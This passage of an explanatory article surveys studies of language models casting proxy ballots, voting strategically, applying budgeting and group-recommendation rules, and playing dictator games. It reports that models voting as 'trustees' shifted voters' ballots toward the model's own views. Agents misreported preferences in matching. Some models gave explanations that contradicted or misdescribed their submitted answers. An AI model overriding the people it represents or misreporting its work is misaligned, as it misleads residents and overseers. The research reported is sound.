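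The number of winners also affects the comparison. In the real vote, equal shares funded 17 projects, and greedy would have funded seven. Two random sets of 17 winners would match on about 26% of pairs, and two random sets of seven on about 17%, so chance alone favors equal shares on this measure. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with only the most popular equal-shares winners, so that both rules had the same number. The advantage shrank from 31.6% to 22.8% but remained statistically significant. With the same control in their tests with randomly missing voters, equal shares was still more robust, but by much less. They advise caution in comparing the stability of the two rules.

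This control removes the advantage of having more winners, but not the effect of price. The shortened list still comes from a rule that favours cheap projects, while under greedy a single expensive winner can use up money that would have funded several others. Running random ballots through equal shares would show how much of the agreement comes from the rule rather than the models. If random ballots also produced 60% or 70% agreement, the models' choices would explain little of the result.

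Resilience can also be a drawback. A rule that always funded the cheapest projects would be perfectly resilient to bad AI ballots because it would ignore all ballots. Equal shares is far from that extreme, but the insensitivity that protects its results from a model's errors can also make them slower to respond when residents change their minds.

Shared errors could be a particular problem for a proportional rule such as equal shares, which is meant to let a minority direct its own part of the budget. If a model misjudges most members of that minority in the same way, their share goes to projects they don't want, and accurate ballots from everyone else don't correct this. The Aarau winners matched fairly well overall, but that doesn't show whether each group got the projects it wanted.

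### Consistency across ballot formats

The researchers also checked whether the same voter expressed the same preferences on different kinds of ballot. People's ballots agreed 97.1% of the time on average, GPT-4o mini's 74.3% and GPT-3.5's 72.1%. Llama 3 8B scored higher than either GPT model, at 76.2%, because it kept choosing from a small set of projects, so its higher consistency does not mean it was more accurate.

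The human figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. In the actual budget vote, residents filled in only one ballot, on which they distributed points. The researchers derived the other formats from it, treating the project with the most points as the single choice and every project with any points as approved, so the ballots could hardly contradict each other. The survey was a fairer test because respondents answered in three formats. But like the students in the Zurich experiment of Yang and colleagues, they could remember their earlier choices, while the models had to produce a new ballot each time.

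The gap matters if a city wants to switch ballot formats, because a resident's AI stand-in could support different projects when asked for a single favourite than when asked to distribute points, even if nothing about the resident had changed. As in the other comparisons, equal shares reduced the effect on the winners, which were 12.2% more consistent across formats than under the greedy method.

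### Voting for people who are likely to abstain

The case for AI ballots is strongest if they can speak for people whose views would otherwise be missing. Majumdar and colleagues looked at three groups of Aarau residents who might be more likely to stay at home: those with weak digital skills, those with little civic engagement and those with little trust in institutions. They removed each group's ballots from the count, replaced some or all of them with AI ballots, and measured how much of the original result came back:

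recovery = (match with AI ballots − match without them) / (1 − match without them)

If removing a group lowers the match with the original result to 80%, and adding AI ballots raises it to 90%, the recovery is 0.10/0.20, or 50%.

In the GPT-3.5 test, AI ballots for 94 of the 126 residents with little engagement recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement under equal shares than AI ballots for randomly chosen residents. The advantage was about 40% for residents with weak digital skills and 25% for those with little trust. AI ballots for residents with an active profile did no better than those for random residents.

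Removing voters at random takes some from every group, so the result changes mostly by chance. When the missing voters have distinct interests, particular projects lose support, and AI ballots that reflect those interests can restore some of it. But the effect was small. Out of 33 projects, AI ballots corrected an average of 0.71 more than they did for the random groups under equal shares, and 0.47 more under greedy. In the hypothetical vote on five projects, removing likely abstainers did not alter the equal-shares result, so the AI ballots had no change to correct.

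A more serious limitation is that all these "abstainers" had voted. The researchers needed real ballots to check the models, so they could only use residents who voted and answered surveys before and after the vote. People who ignore both the election and the surveys may want quite different things, and a city would have no survey answers to build their personas from. The measure of trust is also questionable because it used answers given after the vote, including how satisfied residents were with the outcome. Someone whose favourite projects lost could look distrustful for that reason alone.

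Majumdar and colleagues suggest AI ballots for people who would like to vote but face obstacles, and only until those people take part themselves. They do not recommend replacing voters with AI. An AI ballot cast for someone who abstains on purpose would override that person's choice.

### Voting as someone would, or for their own good

A model that votes on behalf of an absent person, or speaks for them in a discussion group, can act as a delegate and predict their choice, or as a trustee and serve their interests. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues described earlier, models acting as long-term trustees moved toward expert opinion where experts agree and toward the model's default where they don't.

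These may be the same shift. All four models, when asked for their own view, agreed with the experts on every policy that had an expert consensus, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. The trustee might have worked out what was good for the voter, or fallen back on the model's own opinion, which happened to match the experts'. Distinguishing these explanations would require a policy on which the model's default view contradicted the experts, and the experiment included none.

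On contested policies, the models' defaults tended to be liberal, and votes cast as a trustee moved toward them. Average support for more immigration was 59% when a model voted as a delegate and 92% when it voted as a long-term trustee. Votes for Republican profiles shifted the most, and poorer voters' ballots changed more than richer voters'. Agreement with the model's default rose from 54% to 76% for profiles with incomes under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those above $100,000. For Democratic profiles, agreement fell from 92% to 86%, but this was far smaller than the shift among Republicans, so the changes would not cancel out in an election.

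The pattern had exceptions. Claude Sonnet's agreement with its own default on the minimum wage fell from 36% to 28% in the trustee role. GPT-4o mini's support for some policies, including tariffs, depended on how they were phrased, and the researchers suspect that this model was not capable enough to estimate long-term interests reliably. Greater capability did not remove the bias, though, since on contested policies the trustee role moved GPT-4o toward its default about twice as far as it moved the smaller GPT-4o mini.

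A small change in the instructions could therefore change many ballots. An operator who asks a model to vote "in the resident's best interest" may mean only that it should vote carefully, but the phrase could lead the model to override the resident's opinion. The operator should state which role it wants and tell the people the model represents, since Fulay and colleagues argue that any move toward the trustee role should be explicit.

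### Voting strategically

Even if an AI predicts an absent voter's preferences perfectly, there is still a choice between voting honestly and voting strategically on their behalf. Suppose five people choose among candidates A, B and C, the candidate with the most votes wins, and C wins ties. Two people vote for B and two for C. The last voter likes A best and C least. An honest vote for A leaves B and C tied, so C wins. A vote for B makes B the winner, which this voter prefers to C winning.

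The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when at least three candidates can win, every voting rule that doesn't use chance sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot, unless one voter dictates the result.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models find opportunities to gain by voting dishonestly. It contains 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. The model receives its assigned preferences and the other four ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, to find whether a dishonest one would help and which would help most. A dishonest ballot can help in only half of the elections, so the benchmark also detects models that lie for no benefit. The prompts also vary. For example,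 one asks for an honest ballot and another tells the model to get the best winner it can.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report results only for simple reference strategies, not language models, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how often models vote strategically. Always voting honestly finds 0% of the profitable lies, choosing a random valid ballot finds 22%, and the program finds all of them.

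The closest evidence comes from matching, in which participants rank the partners or places they want and a procedure assigns them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave language-model agents full information about everyone's preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places by first choices before considering second choices, agents that misreported their preferences got better matches and left others with worse ones. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, agents that misreported often ended up worse off. The researchers could not tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rules or overthought their strategy.

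The Aarau personas had no such opportunity because their prompts contained no information about how others would vote. A personal voting assistant with access to opinion polls would have one. If many assistants used the same model, they might all abandon the same candidate at once, and their ballots would no longer reflect the voters' preferences.

### Predicting the winners without simulating voters

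A city that only wants to know which projects will be popular may not need personas. Zambrano, Contet and colleagues used past election results to predict which proposals would do well in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw (*Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, 2026). They wanted to help officials sort through large numbers of proposals before the vote, with residents still making the final decision.

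When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 the full list of projects and asked for the most popular ones, the models' selections were close to random. Adding the previous year's winners made the selections worse, partly because the models invented more projects that were not on the list.

Asking the model to estimate each project's votes and then ranking the projects by these estimates worked better. The most successful prompt overall also included the results of similar projects from the previous vote, some from the same district. Measured with Kendall's tau, the rankings often matched the real ones better than those of conventional machine learning. For Warsaw's 2023 vote, Mistral Large 3 reached 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the best conventional model. This is close to the 0.54 that GPT-4 Turbo achieved with personas in Zurich, although the two votes are too different for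 a direct comparison. The predictions also required no personal data about voters.

Even a good ranking can produce a poor shortlist. In Toulouse's 2024 vote, the greedy rule funded 72 of 183 projects. When Zambrano and colleagues gave the models full project descriptions, every version ranked at least one of these winners 140th or lower. A shortlist taken from any of these rankings could have kept all the winners only by removing fewer than a quarter of the proposals.

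The method also predicts only totals, while the result under equal shares depends on which voters support which projects. A city that uses equal shares could use the predictions to rank proposals by expected popularity, but not to calculate the expected winners.

Relying on past results can also make a shortlist conservative. Zambrano and colleagues note that a project the city has already funded would score highly, even though there is no reason to fund it again. An unusual proposal may have no similar predecessor, and if a low estimate keeps it off the ballot, residents can't vote on it and the estimate is never tested. People who submit proposals might also learn to write descriptions that resemble past winners. The researchers therefore recommend using the predictions as one factor among several and having people review the list.

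## Models told to apply a stated rule to other people's votes

Once the ballots in a budget vote are in, calculating the result takes only arithmetic. A spreadsheet can run utilitarian greedy in a fraction of a second, and anyone who runs it on the same ballots gets the same result. A language model given the rule and the votes therefore has a correct answer to reach, and any other answer is an execution error. Researchers have still asked models to do this count, partly to test their reasoning and partly because a model can also read preferences that a formula can't, such as written comments.

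Damle and Faltings ran the most detailed test with budget votes. They used 24 elections from the Pabulib library, each with about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The ballots come from controlled elections that Fairstein and colleagues held on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the voters were real but no city spent any money. Damle and Faltings left out most of the library's files because they could not compute the correct solution for many of them, some lacked personal details about the voters, and some were too long for the models to process at once.

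The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a version of it that Nvidia had trained further, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They worked in text, without a calculator or code. They saw the votes as lists of project numbers or as sentences, or saw no votes and only each voter's age, sex and education. Damle and Faltings also varied the instructions:

- **Greedy prompt:** calculate each project's votes per unit of cost, sort the projects by that figure, and go down the list funding whatever still fits.
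- **Knapsack prompt:** treat the task as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of packing the most value into a bag of limited size, and then follow much the same steps.
- **Hill-climbing prompt:** draw up five small sets of projects by different criteria, pool them, and apply the same sorting to the pool.

They scored the answers on usable output and welfare. Usable output is the share of elections in which the model followed the required format and stayed within the budget. Welfare is the total benefit voters get from the funded projects, divided by the benefit they would get under the utilitarian greedy rule, so a score of 1 means the model's choice benefited voters as much as the rule's.

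| Average over models and prompts | Votes as numbers | Votes withheld | Votes in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable output | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Welfare relative to greedy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

A city could not have used 20% to 28% of the models' answers. On average, the models' choices gave voters about two thirds of the benefit the rule would have given.

Neither score directly measures whether a model followed the rule. A model that funded only one cheap project would get a perfect score for usable output, and another could score close to 1 on welfare while choosing different projects from the rule's. A stricter test would count how often the model's list exactly matched the rule's.

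### Why the greedy prompt gave the poorest results

A model that followed the greedy prompt correctly should have matched the reference every time, yet this prompt produced the lowest welfare. The table averages results across the three models.

| Welfare relative to greedy | Votes as numbers | Votes withheld | Votes in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy prompt | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Knapsack prompt | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
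| Hill-climbing prompt | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

When the models received votes as numbers, usable output was almost the same under all three prompts, at 0.80 to 0.83, so the gap comes mainly from which projects the models funded.

Damle and Faltings read the models' explanations and found that the models followed the order loosely, skipping or rearranging projects, and often stopped with much of the budget unspent. One output from Llama 3.1 70B shows both problems.

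| Place in the model's list | Project | Cost | Votes | Votes per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | $8,000 | 38 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 2 | $13,000 | 39 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 23 | $40,000 | 36 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 13 | $24,000 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 14 | $25,000 | 41 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 3 | $27,000 | 48 | 1.78 |

The model calculated all six ratios correctly but sorted them wrongly, putting project 23 third although it has the lowest ratio. This did no harm, because all six projects fit in the budget. A much more serious error was stopping after spending only $137,000 of the $500,000. The model wrote that the next project would exceed the budget but did not name that project. Correctly applying the rule to the same election would have spent $481,400.

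Loose sorting and early stopping explain how the models fell short, but not why they did worse with the greedy prompt. All three prompts specify the same ratio and the same sorting, and the knapsack prompt describes the procedure almost as fully as the greedy one. With numerical votes, Qwen's welfare was 0.59 under the greedy prompt and 0.90 under the knapsack prompt, while the Nvidia model's was slightly lower under the knapsack prompt, at 0.51 compared with 0.55. These differences look like sensitivity to wording that should not matter, and they don't show that the greedy rule itself is hard to follow.

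The models' low scores may also be partly due to the reference used to judge them. For two sample elections, Damle and Faltings print what they call the actual greedy order, which ranks projects by total votes, although the prompt asked for votes per unit of cost. Both are versions of the greedy rule. If a voter's benefit is the money spent on projects they support, cost cancels out of the ratio of benefit to cost, leaving only the votes. But the prompt defined benefit as the number of votes. In one of these elections, Qwen funded five projects in exact order of votes per unit of cost and chose the same set as the reference, but Damle and Faltings still call its order loose. If they calculated welfare on the same basis as the reference order, a model could have lost points for following the prompt, although leaving $363,000 unspent would still be a mistake.

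### An explanation that contradicts the answer

In another election with a budget of $500,000, Llama 3.1 70B chose projects 5, 3, 1, 22 and 12 and wrote that they had the most votes. It calculated their total cost as $815,825 (the correct sum is $815,625) and wrote that this was over budget. It then wrote that it had cut the list to projects 5, 3 and 1, but the allocation it submitted still contained all five.

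The votes and costs in its explanation are enough to work out what the rule would have done with these five projects.

| Project | Votes | Cost | Votes per $100,000 | Greedy decision | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | $50,000 | 30.0 | funded | $450,000 |
| 3 | 37 | $128,605 | 28.8 | funded | $321,395 |
| 5 | 50 | $239,676 | 20.9 | funded | $81,719 |
| 1 | 10 | $77,344 | 12.9 | funded | $4,375 |
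| 22 | 17 | $320,000 | 5.3 | too expensive | $4,375 |

The rule funds four of the five, for $495,625, and sorting by total votes gives the same four. So the shortened list in the explanation was also wrong, because it dropped project 12, which cost $50,000, when $54,375 was still available. The submitted allocation would have overspent the budget by $315,625.

Damle and Faltings count this case as a failure because only the allocation would take effect. The order of the answer may explain the contradiction. The prompt asked for the reasoning before the allocation, but the printed output gives the allocation first. A language model writes from beginning to end and can't go back, so if it wrote the allocation first, its later reasoning couldn't change it. Reasoning models are less prone to this mistake because they work through a problem before they answer.

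An operator can catch an overspent budget with one line of code. It is harder to notice when a list stays within the budget but leaves out a project it should have included, and a fluent explanation may discourage people from checking.

### Do worded preferences work better than numbers?

Damle and Faltings suggest, on weak evidence, that models may handle preferences stated in ordinary language better than numerical votes. If so, cities could collect opinions in people's own words.

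The reported averages favor worded votes by only 0.03, and the gap should be slightly smaller, because the nine results behind the 0.67 for numerical votes average 0.68. Worded votes gave higher welfare in four of the nine combinations of model and prompt, and lower welfare in the other five. Their whole advantage comes from the Nvidia model with the knapsack prompt, which scored 0.51 on numbers and 0.77 on words. Without that combination, numbers lead by 0.70 to 0.69. Numbers produced more usable output in six of the nine combinations. The smaller models that Damle and Faltings tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, also did better with numbers, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.50 on words.

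The worded votes were also unlike what a resident would write. GPT-4o produced them from the original ballots, and they still list the project numbers, as in "I voted for Projects 1, 2, and 4", followed by the projects' themes, so a model could ignore everything but the numbers. A real comment might complain about a dangerous crossing without naming any project, and the model would have to decide which proposal, if any, the comment supports.

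More surprisingly, withholding the votes did not lower average welfare at all. Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that the models can infer preferences from voters' personal details. When they compared the quarter of projects that each model expected to be most popular with the real top quarter, the overlap was 31% to 47%, somewhat better than the 25% expected from chance. But the models could still see every project's cost, and funding as many cheap projects as possible, regardless of voters' preferences, might also do fairly well. Without a score for that strategy, it is hard to say how much the inferred preferences contributed.

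The system prompt for this version also gave conflicting instructions. It required the greedy algorithm, but one of its listed goals was a balanced allocation that reflects the community's diverse preferences. As the example with projects A, B and C showed, the greedy rule can leave a large minority with nothing. A model that departed from the rule in this version may have been following the instruction to balance the allocation.

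An additional test shows how much the welfare score depends on its reference. Damle and Faltings marked a random half of the projects as conflicting, so that a city could build only one of them, and adapted the greedy rule to respect that limit. With numerical votes, the three models scored 0.76 to 0.87, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 under the greedy prompt in the easier task, and they beat the reference in some elections.

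The models had not necessarily improved, because the adapted rule can produce very poor results. Suppose 100 voters choose among three conflicting projects. Two of them each cost $1 and have one vote, and the third costs the full $500,000 budget and has 98 votes. The rule ranks projects by votes per dollar, so it funds a $1 project, which satisfies one voter and blocks the project that 98 wanted. A model that ignored the rule and picked the popular project would score 98 on a scale where 1 is supposed to mean a good result.

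### Named rules and larger groups

In group recommendation, a simpler version of the same task, a few people rate restaurants or films and a system picks one for all of them. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested whether small models could make this choice by following a rule described in the prompt. One of their sample groups has two members and five items.

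| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Second member | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

They used four rules:

- **Additive utilitarian** picks the highest total, which is item 5 with 16.
- **Least misery** picks the item whose lowest rating is highest. This is also item 5, which nobody rates below 7.
- **Most pleasure** picks the highest single rating, so items 1 and 4 tie with 10.
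- **Approval voting** picks the item with the most ratings above a threshold. If the threshold is 6, that is item 5 again.

The researchers generated 1,000 groups of 2, 4 or 8 members with random ratings of 5 to 50 items, for a total of 10 to 400 ratings per group. For each group, they chose one rule at random and asked four models small enough to run on a local computer to apply it. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, found a correct winner in 83% of groups, Mistral 7B in 73%, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each in 56%.

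Phi-4 was almost perfect up to 80 ratings and got worse from 100 onward. How fast it declined depended on the layout of the data, as the next table shows for groups with 50 items.

| Phi-4's accuracy | Ratings listed by item | Ratings listed by member | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ratings | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 200 ratings | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 ratings | 40% | 16% | 40% |

All three layouts contain the same information. Listing by item probably helps because every rule starts by combining the ratings for one item, and this layout puts those ratings together. With a list organized by member, the model has to collect them from different parts of the prompt. Ballots come one voter at a time, so a city that pasted them in unchanged would be using the layout with the lowest accuracy of the three.

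Three solved examples raised Phi-4's accuracy on these large groups from 57% to 85%, and at 400 ratings they raised it to 71%. Asking for an explanation hardly helped (59%), and replacing the anonymous items with film titles lowered accuracy slightly, to 53%.

Accuracy also varied by rule, from 82% for most pleasure to 58% for least misery. These figures overstate how well the models applied the rules, especially most pleasure. Waterschoot and colleagues accepted an answer if it included any of the tied winners. With eight members and ratings from 0 to 10, more than half of the 50 items would get a 10 from at least one member and tie for first under most pleasure, so a model could pick an item at random and be right more than half the time. Mistral also scored higher by listing too many items, 3.8 on average when the rules produced 2.9.

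### Explanations and the rule a result resembles

Models can describe a rule more easily than they can apply it, so an explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its choice. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) asked four small models for the ten best items for a group and an explanation a layperson could understand. This time the prompt named no rule. Each of the 1,500 groups had four members, with random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 anonymous items. The researchers compared each list with those the four rules would produce.

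Llama, Mistral and Phi-4 came closest to the highest totals. Their explanations often mentioned averaging, which is consistent with this because every item had four ratings, so averages and totals give the same order. Gemma 3's lists were closest to the most-pleasure rule for 25 and 50 items, but 74% to 84% of its explanations also mentioned averages. This mismatch alone doesn't prove that Gemma's explanations were false, because the difference in resemblance was small (0.95 and 0.91 for 25 items, where 1 is a perfect match). Different rules often favour the same items, so a list can resemble a rule that the model never used.

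Other explanations were clearly unfounded. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity and 75% of Llama's mentioned similarity between members or items. The items had only random numbers, with no names, genres or descriptions, so the models had little basis for such judgements. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it, so a group could not have used them to check the result.

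These claims could mislead a city more than an obvious arithmetic error. A resident who reads that the funded projects were chosen for diversity may accept that reason, even if the model dropped a popular project by mistake.

### Who chooses the rule when none is stated

Newer models can apply simple rules without error, but a user who doesn't state a rule leaves the choice to the model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, August 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on groups of two people and five options. Du constructed most of the groups so that the highest-total and least-misery rules gave different winners, as in this example.

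| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but the user rates it only 1. Both rate D a 4. Either answer is wrong only if someone has specified a rule that excludes it.

When Du specified the rule, the three models were right in all 1,500 trials. When the user only asked for a recommendation, the models picked one option in 93% to 98% of these conflicts, usually without first asking how to balance the two people's wishes, and their choices varied widely.

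| Share of choices with the highest total | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the remaining choices matched least misery. In the example above, when the user let the model choose the method, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D.

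These are default values, since the same models could carry out either rule perfectly, but they are not stable. Without any instruction, GPT almost always chose the highest total, but it did so in just over half of cases when the ratings came from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. A city that tests a model once and concludes that it uses the highest total could get a different outcome from the same votes the next day.

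When the user added a short instruction reserving the decision about how to balance the preferences, the models almost never picked an option in the conflict cases. They showed which approach led to which result and asked the user to choose. When both people had the same favourite, GPT still recommended it every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 83%.

When the two people had different favourites but both rules gave the same winner, the models differed on whether to ask a question first. Claude made a recommendation in 65% of these cases, Qwen in 20% and GPT in 1%. Asking is defensible, because a third rule might pick something else, but a city would not want a question about every project. Stating the rule in advance removes both the doubt about which rule applies and the need to ask.

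### Longer counts and reasoning models

Du's 1,500 correct answers show that current models can apply both rules, but each case contained only ten ratings, and Phi-4, a far smaller model, was almost perfect with 80 ratings. An election with 75 voters and 20 projects has 1,500 possible approvals, so longer tasks give a better idea of how models perform at that scale.

*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025) gave models two groups of equal size, along with each person's ranking of everyone in the other group. The models had to pair people across the groups so that no two people preferred each other to their assigned partners. A standard algorithm, deferred acceptance, always finds such a pairing. Everyone in one group proposes to their favourite, each person in the other group keeps the best offer so far and rejects the rest, and rejected people propose to their next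 choice until everyone has a partner.

Reasoning models did well with 10 people per side. With 50 per side and random rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 8% of the problems, while OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and the other models solved none. Writing out the algorithm step by step in the prompt made no real difference, because the models' errors came from losing track of hundreds of proposals, not from unfamiliarity with the algorithm.

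Even a low error rate adds up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, it completes 5 steps without error 95% of the time but 95 steps only 38% of the time. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested procedures of these two lengths. From 5 steps to 95, the share of answers that showed the required number of steps fell by 54 and 57 percentage points for the two worst-affected models, and by 20.5 points for a model with about a trillion parameters. Most of the failures were answers with too few steps, similar to the early stopping in the budget votes. Only 36.9% of the answers with the right number of steps had every step correct.

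Models have similar trouble counting opinions in long texts. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) asked models to classify many short texts, such as by sentiment, and answer questions about the totals. Most models scored below 50% when the input reached 128,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel. They could classify individual texts easily but made their mistakes when finding the relevant ones and adding up the results.

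More reasoning did not reliably help. For GPT-5 nano, a higher reasoning setting improved results on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to label every text in turn and ran out of space, so 56% of its answers examined contained no result.

The matching and text-counting results come mostly from 2025 models, and newer ones may well handle longer inputs. Nobody seems to have repeated the 24 budget elections with a 2026 model, so it is unclear how many of those errors remain. Greedy is also one of the easiest budgeting rules. Equal shares requires updating every supporter's remaining money after each purchase, and its completion step repeats the procedure many times. A model that applies greedy correctly in text could still fail at equal shares.

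### Handing the count to code

A city has little reason to let a model count votes in text, because a program can do it exactly. Published software already implements utilitarian greedy and equal shares. If a city wants a new rule, a model can write it as code. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, had GPT-4o mini write short Python functions that assign each project a priority score. A program then ran each function on past elections, funded projects from the highest score down, and measured the results. The model wrote new versions based on the best functions.

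One of the resulting rules gives each project this score:

score = √(share of voters who approve it) / (1 + cost / budget)

In the example with projects A, B and C, A and B each have 60% approval and each cost half the budget, so they each score 0.775 / 1.5, or 0.52. C has 40% approval and costs 40% of the budget, so it scores 0.632 / 1.4, or 0.45. The rule funds A and B, as utilitarian greedy does. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and the program will give the same answer each time.

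Thach and colleagues used 617 real elections from the US, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands and kept those with at least 1,000 voters for testing. They measured welfare as a share of the highest possible total. For fairness, they looked at groups of voters who agree on certain projects and are numerous enough to deserve the money to fund them, and checked whether even the worst-off member of each group got as much as those projects would have provided. A fairness score of 1 means every group they checked met this standard.

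| Larger elections with approval ballots, benefit measured by project cost | Welfare | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian greedy | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Equal shares with a completion step | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Rules written by the model | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The model's rules were therefore close to equal shares, with slightly more welfare and slightly less fairness. When the researchers instead measured benefit by the number of funded projects, ordinary greedy was fairer than the model's rules (0.97 versus 0.94) and had almost the same welfare (0.98 versus 0.99).

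A city can find mistakes in vote-counting code by running it on old elections and comparing the results with those of established software. It can also publish the code before anyone votes. A model working in text may make an error in one count and not the next, so a successful trial run is much less reassuring.

Ordinary code cannot interpret residents' written comments, so preferences expressed this way still need a model. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a system could label each text separately and have a program add up the labels. For a budget vote, the model would turn each comment into a list of supported projects, the resident could confirm or correct the list, and the program would count the votes. Residents could then spot the model's misreadings on their own ballots.

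Another arrangement uses code to do the counting and a model to choose among the results. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, built a restaurant recommender that calculates what six rules would recommend to a group. A small model, trained on 288 people's judgements of such recommendations, predicts how fair, satisfying and agreeable each one would seem. The system then presents the one that scores best on the measure its operator selected. In a study with 284 people, this method received the highest average rating for group consensus.

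This removes execution errors from the count, but the choice of rule now depends on predicted approval, which is a proxy objective. The model was trained on ratings from people judging recommendations for imaginary groups, who may have minded a bad outcome less than a member who had to live with it. A group choosing a restaurant can easily overrule a poor suggestion. But in a public budget, residents would not know which rule applied until after they had voted, and those whose projects lost could reasonably ask whether another rule would have funded them.

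## Dictator games, in which the model splits money with another player

In a dictator game, a model receives a sum of money, usually imaginary, and decides how much to give to another player, who can't change the result. Unlike most of the models in the previous section, it has no votes to count and no rule to follow. Economists use the game to study generosity, because a player who cared only about money would give nothing.

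People give away about 28% of the money on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by the economist Christoph Engel. Ma's 2024 paper *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* quotes his breakdown, in which about 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an online record of attempts to reproduce Engel's results, lists a 2014 reanalysis that confirmed most of them but found that choices change significantly when players can also take money from the other person.

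What people do in the game also differs from what they think is right. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how appropriate each way of splitting £10 in whole pounds was, and paid a bonus to those whose rating matched the most common one. Half of them read that a person had made the split, and the others that a language model had made it on a person's behalf. Participants judged the model's offers more harshly overall, but both groups considered the same split most appropriate. In dictator games, people normally consider an equal split most appropriate, so a model that gives half follows the norm, while one that gives 28% imitates what the average person does. Someone who lets a model split their money might want either, or might want to keep it all.

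### What the game can show about a model

Unlike a person, a model loses nothing by giving away $5, because the money exists only in the prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that experimenters can't pay a model and can only tell it to maximise imaginary earnings.

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) tried to create a real stake. In December 2022, they offered four OpenAI models tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells the use of its models. They first checked whether each model would take as many tokens as possible when this affected nobody else. One prompt asked how many tokens to accept and another how many to refuse, so a model that always gave the largest number would fail one of them. Only text-davinci-003 passed, choosing the highest payoff in 92% of trials.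 In the dictator game, it gave the experimenter a median of 22% of the tokens, a charity 24%, and other OpenAI models 32% to 36%.

The check is useful because a model can't knowingly give anything up unless it can tell which option pays more. But buying tokens earns money for OpenAI, and the experiment doesn't show that the model benefits from being used more.

The game therefore can't measure sacrifice in a model. It can show how a model splits money by default, because the prompt usually sets no standard for the split, and whether irrelevant wording changes that default. It is weaker evidence of how a model would divide money among other people, where it has no share to keep.

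### Half, in most wordings

In Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, eight models received $10 to divide between themselves and another participant. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction and ran each one ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and setting. They then varied one element at a time, with eight versions of each:

- **System prompt:** none, three short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four long ones from DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products.
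- **Amount:** small and large numbers, some with 10 or 20 decimal places.
- **Unit:** various currencies and ways of writing them, litres of water, and kilograms of rice.

Most models usually split the money 50/50 in every version of the game. When they did not, they tended to give more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave most of it away, while Qwen 2.5 7B was more likely than the others to keep the larger share.

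Short system prompts had little effect, but some long ones mattered. DeepSeek's prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama models markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. Companies write such prompts for general-purpose chatbots, so an operator could change how much a model gives away without intending to. The researchers tested each prompt only as a whole, so it is unclear whether its length, its tone or a particular sentence caused the shift.

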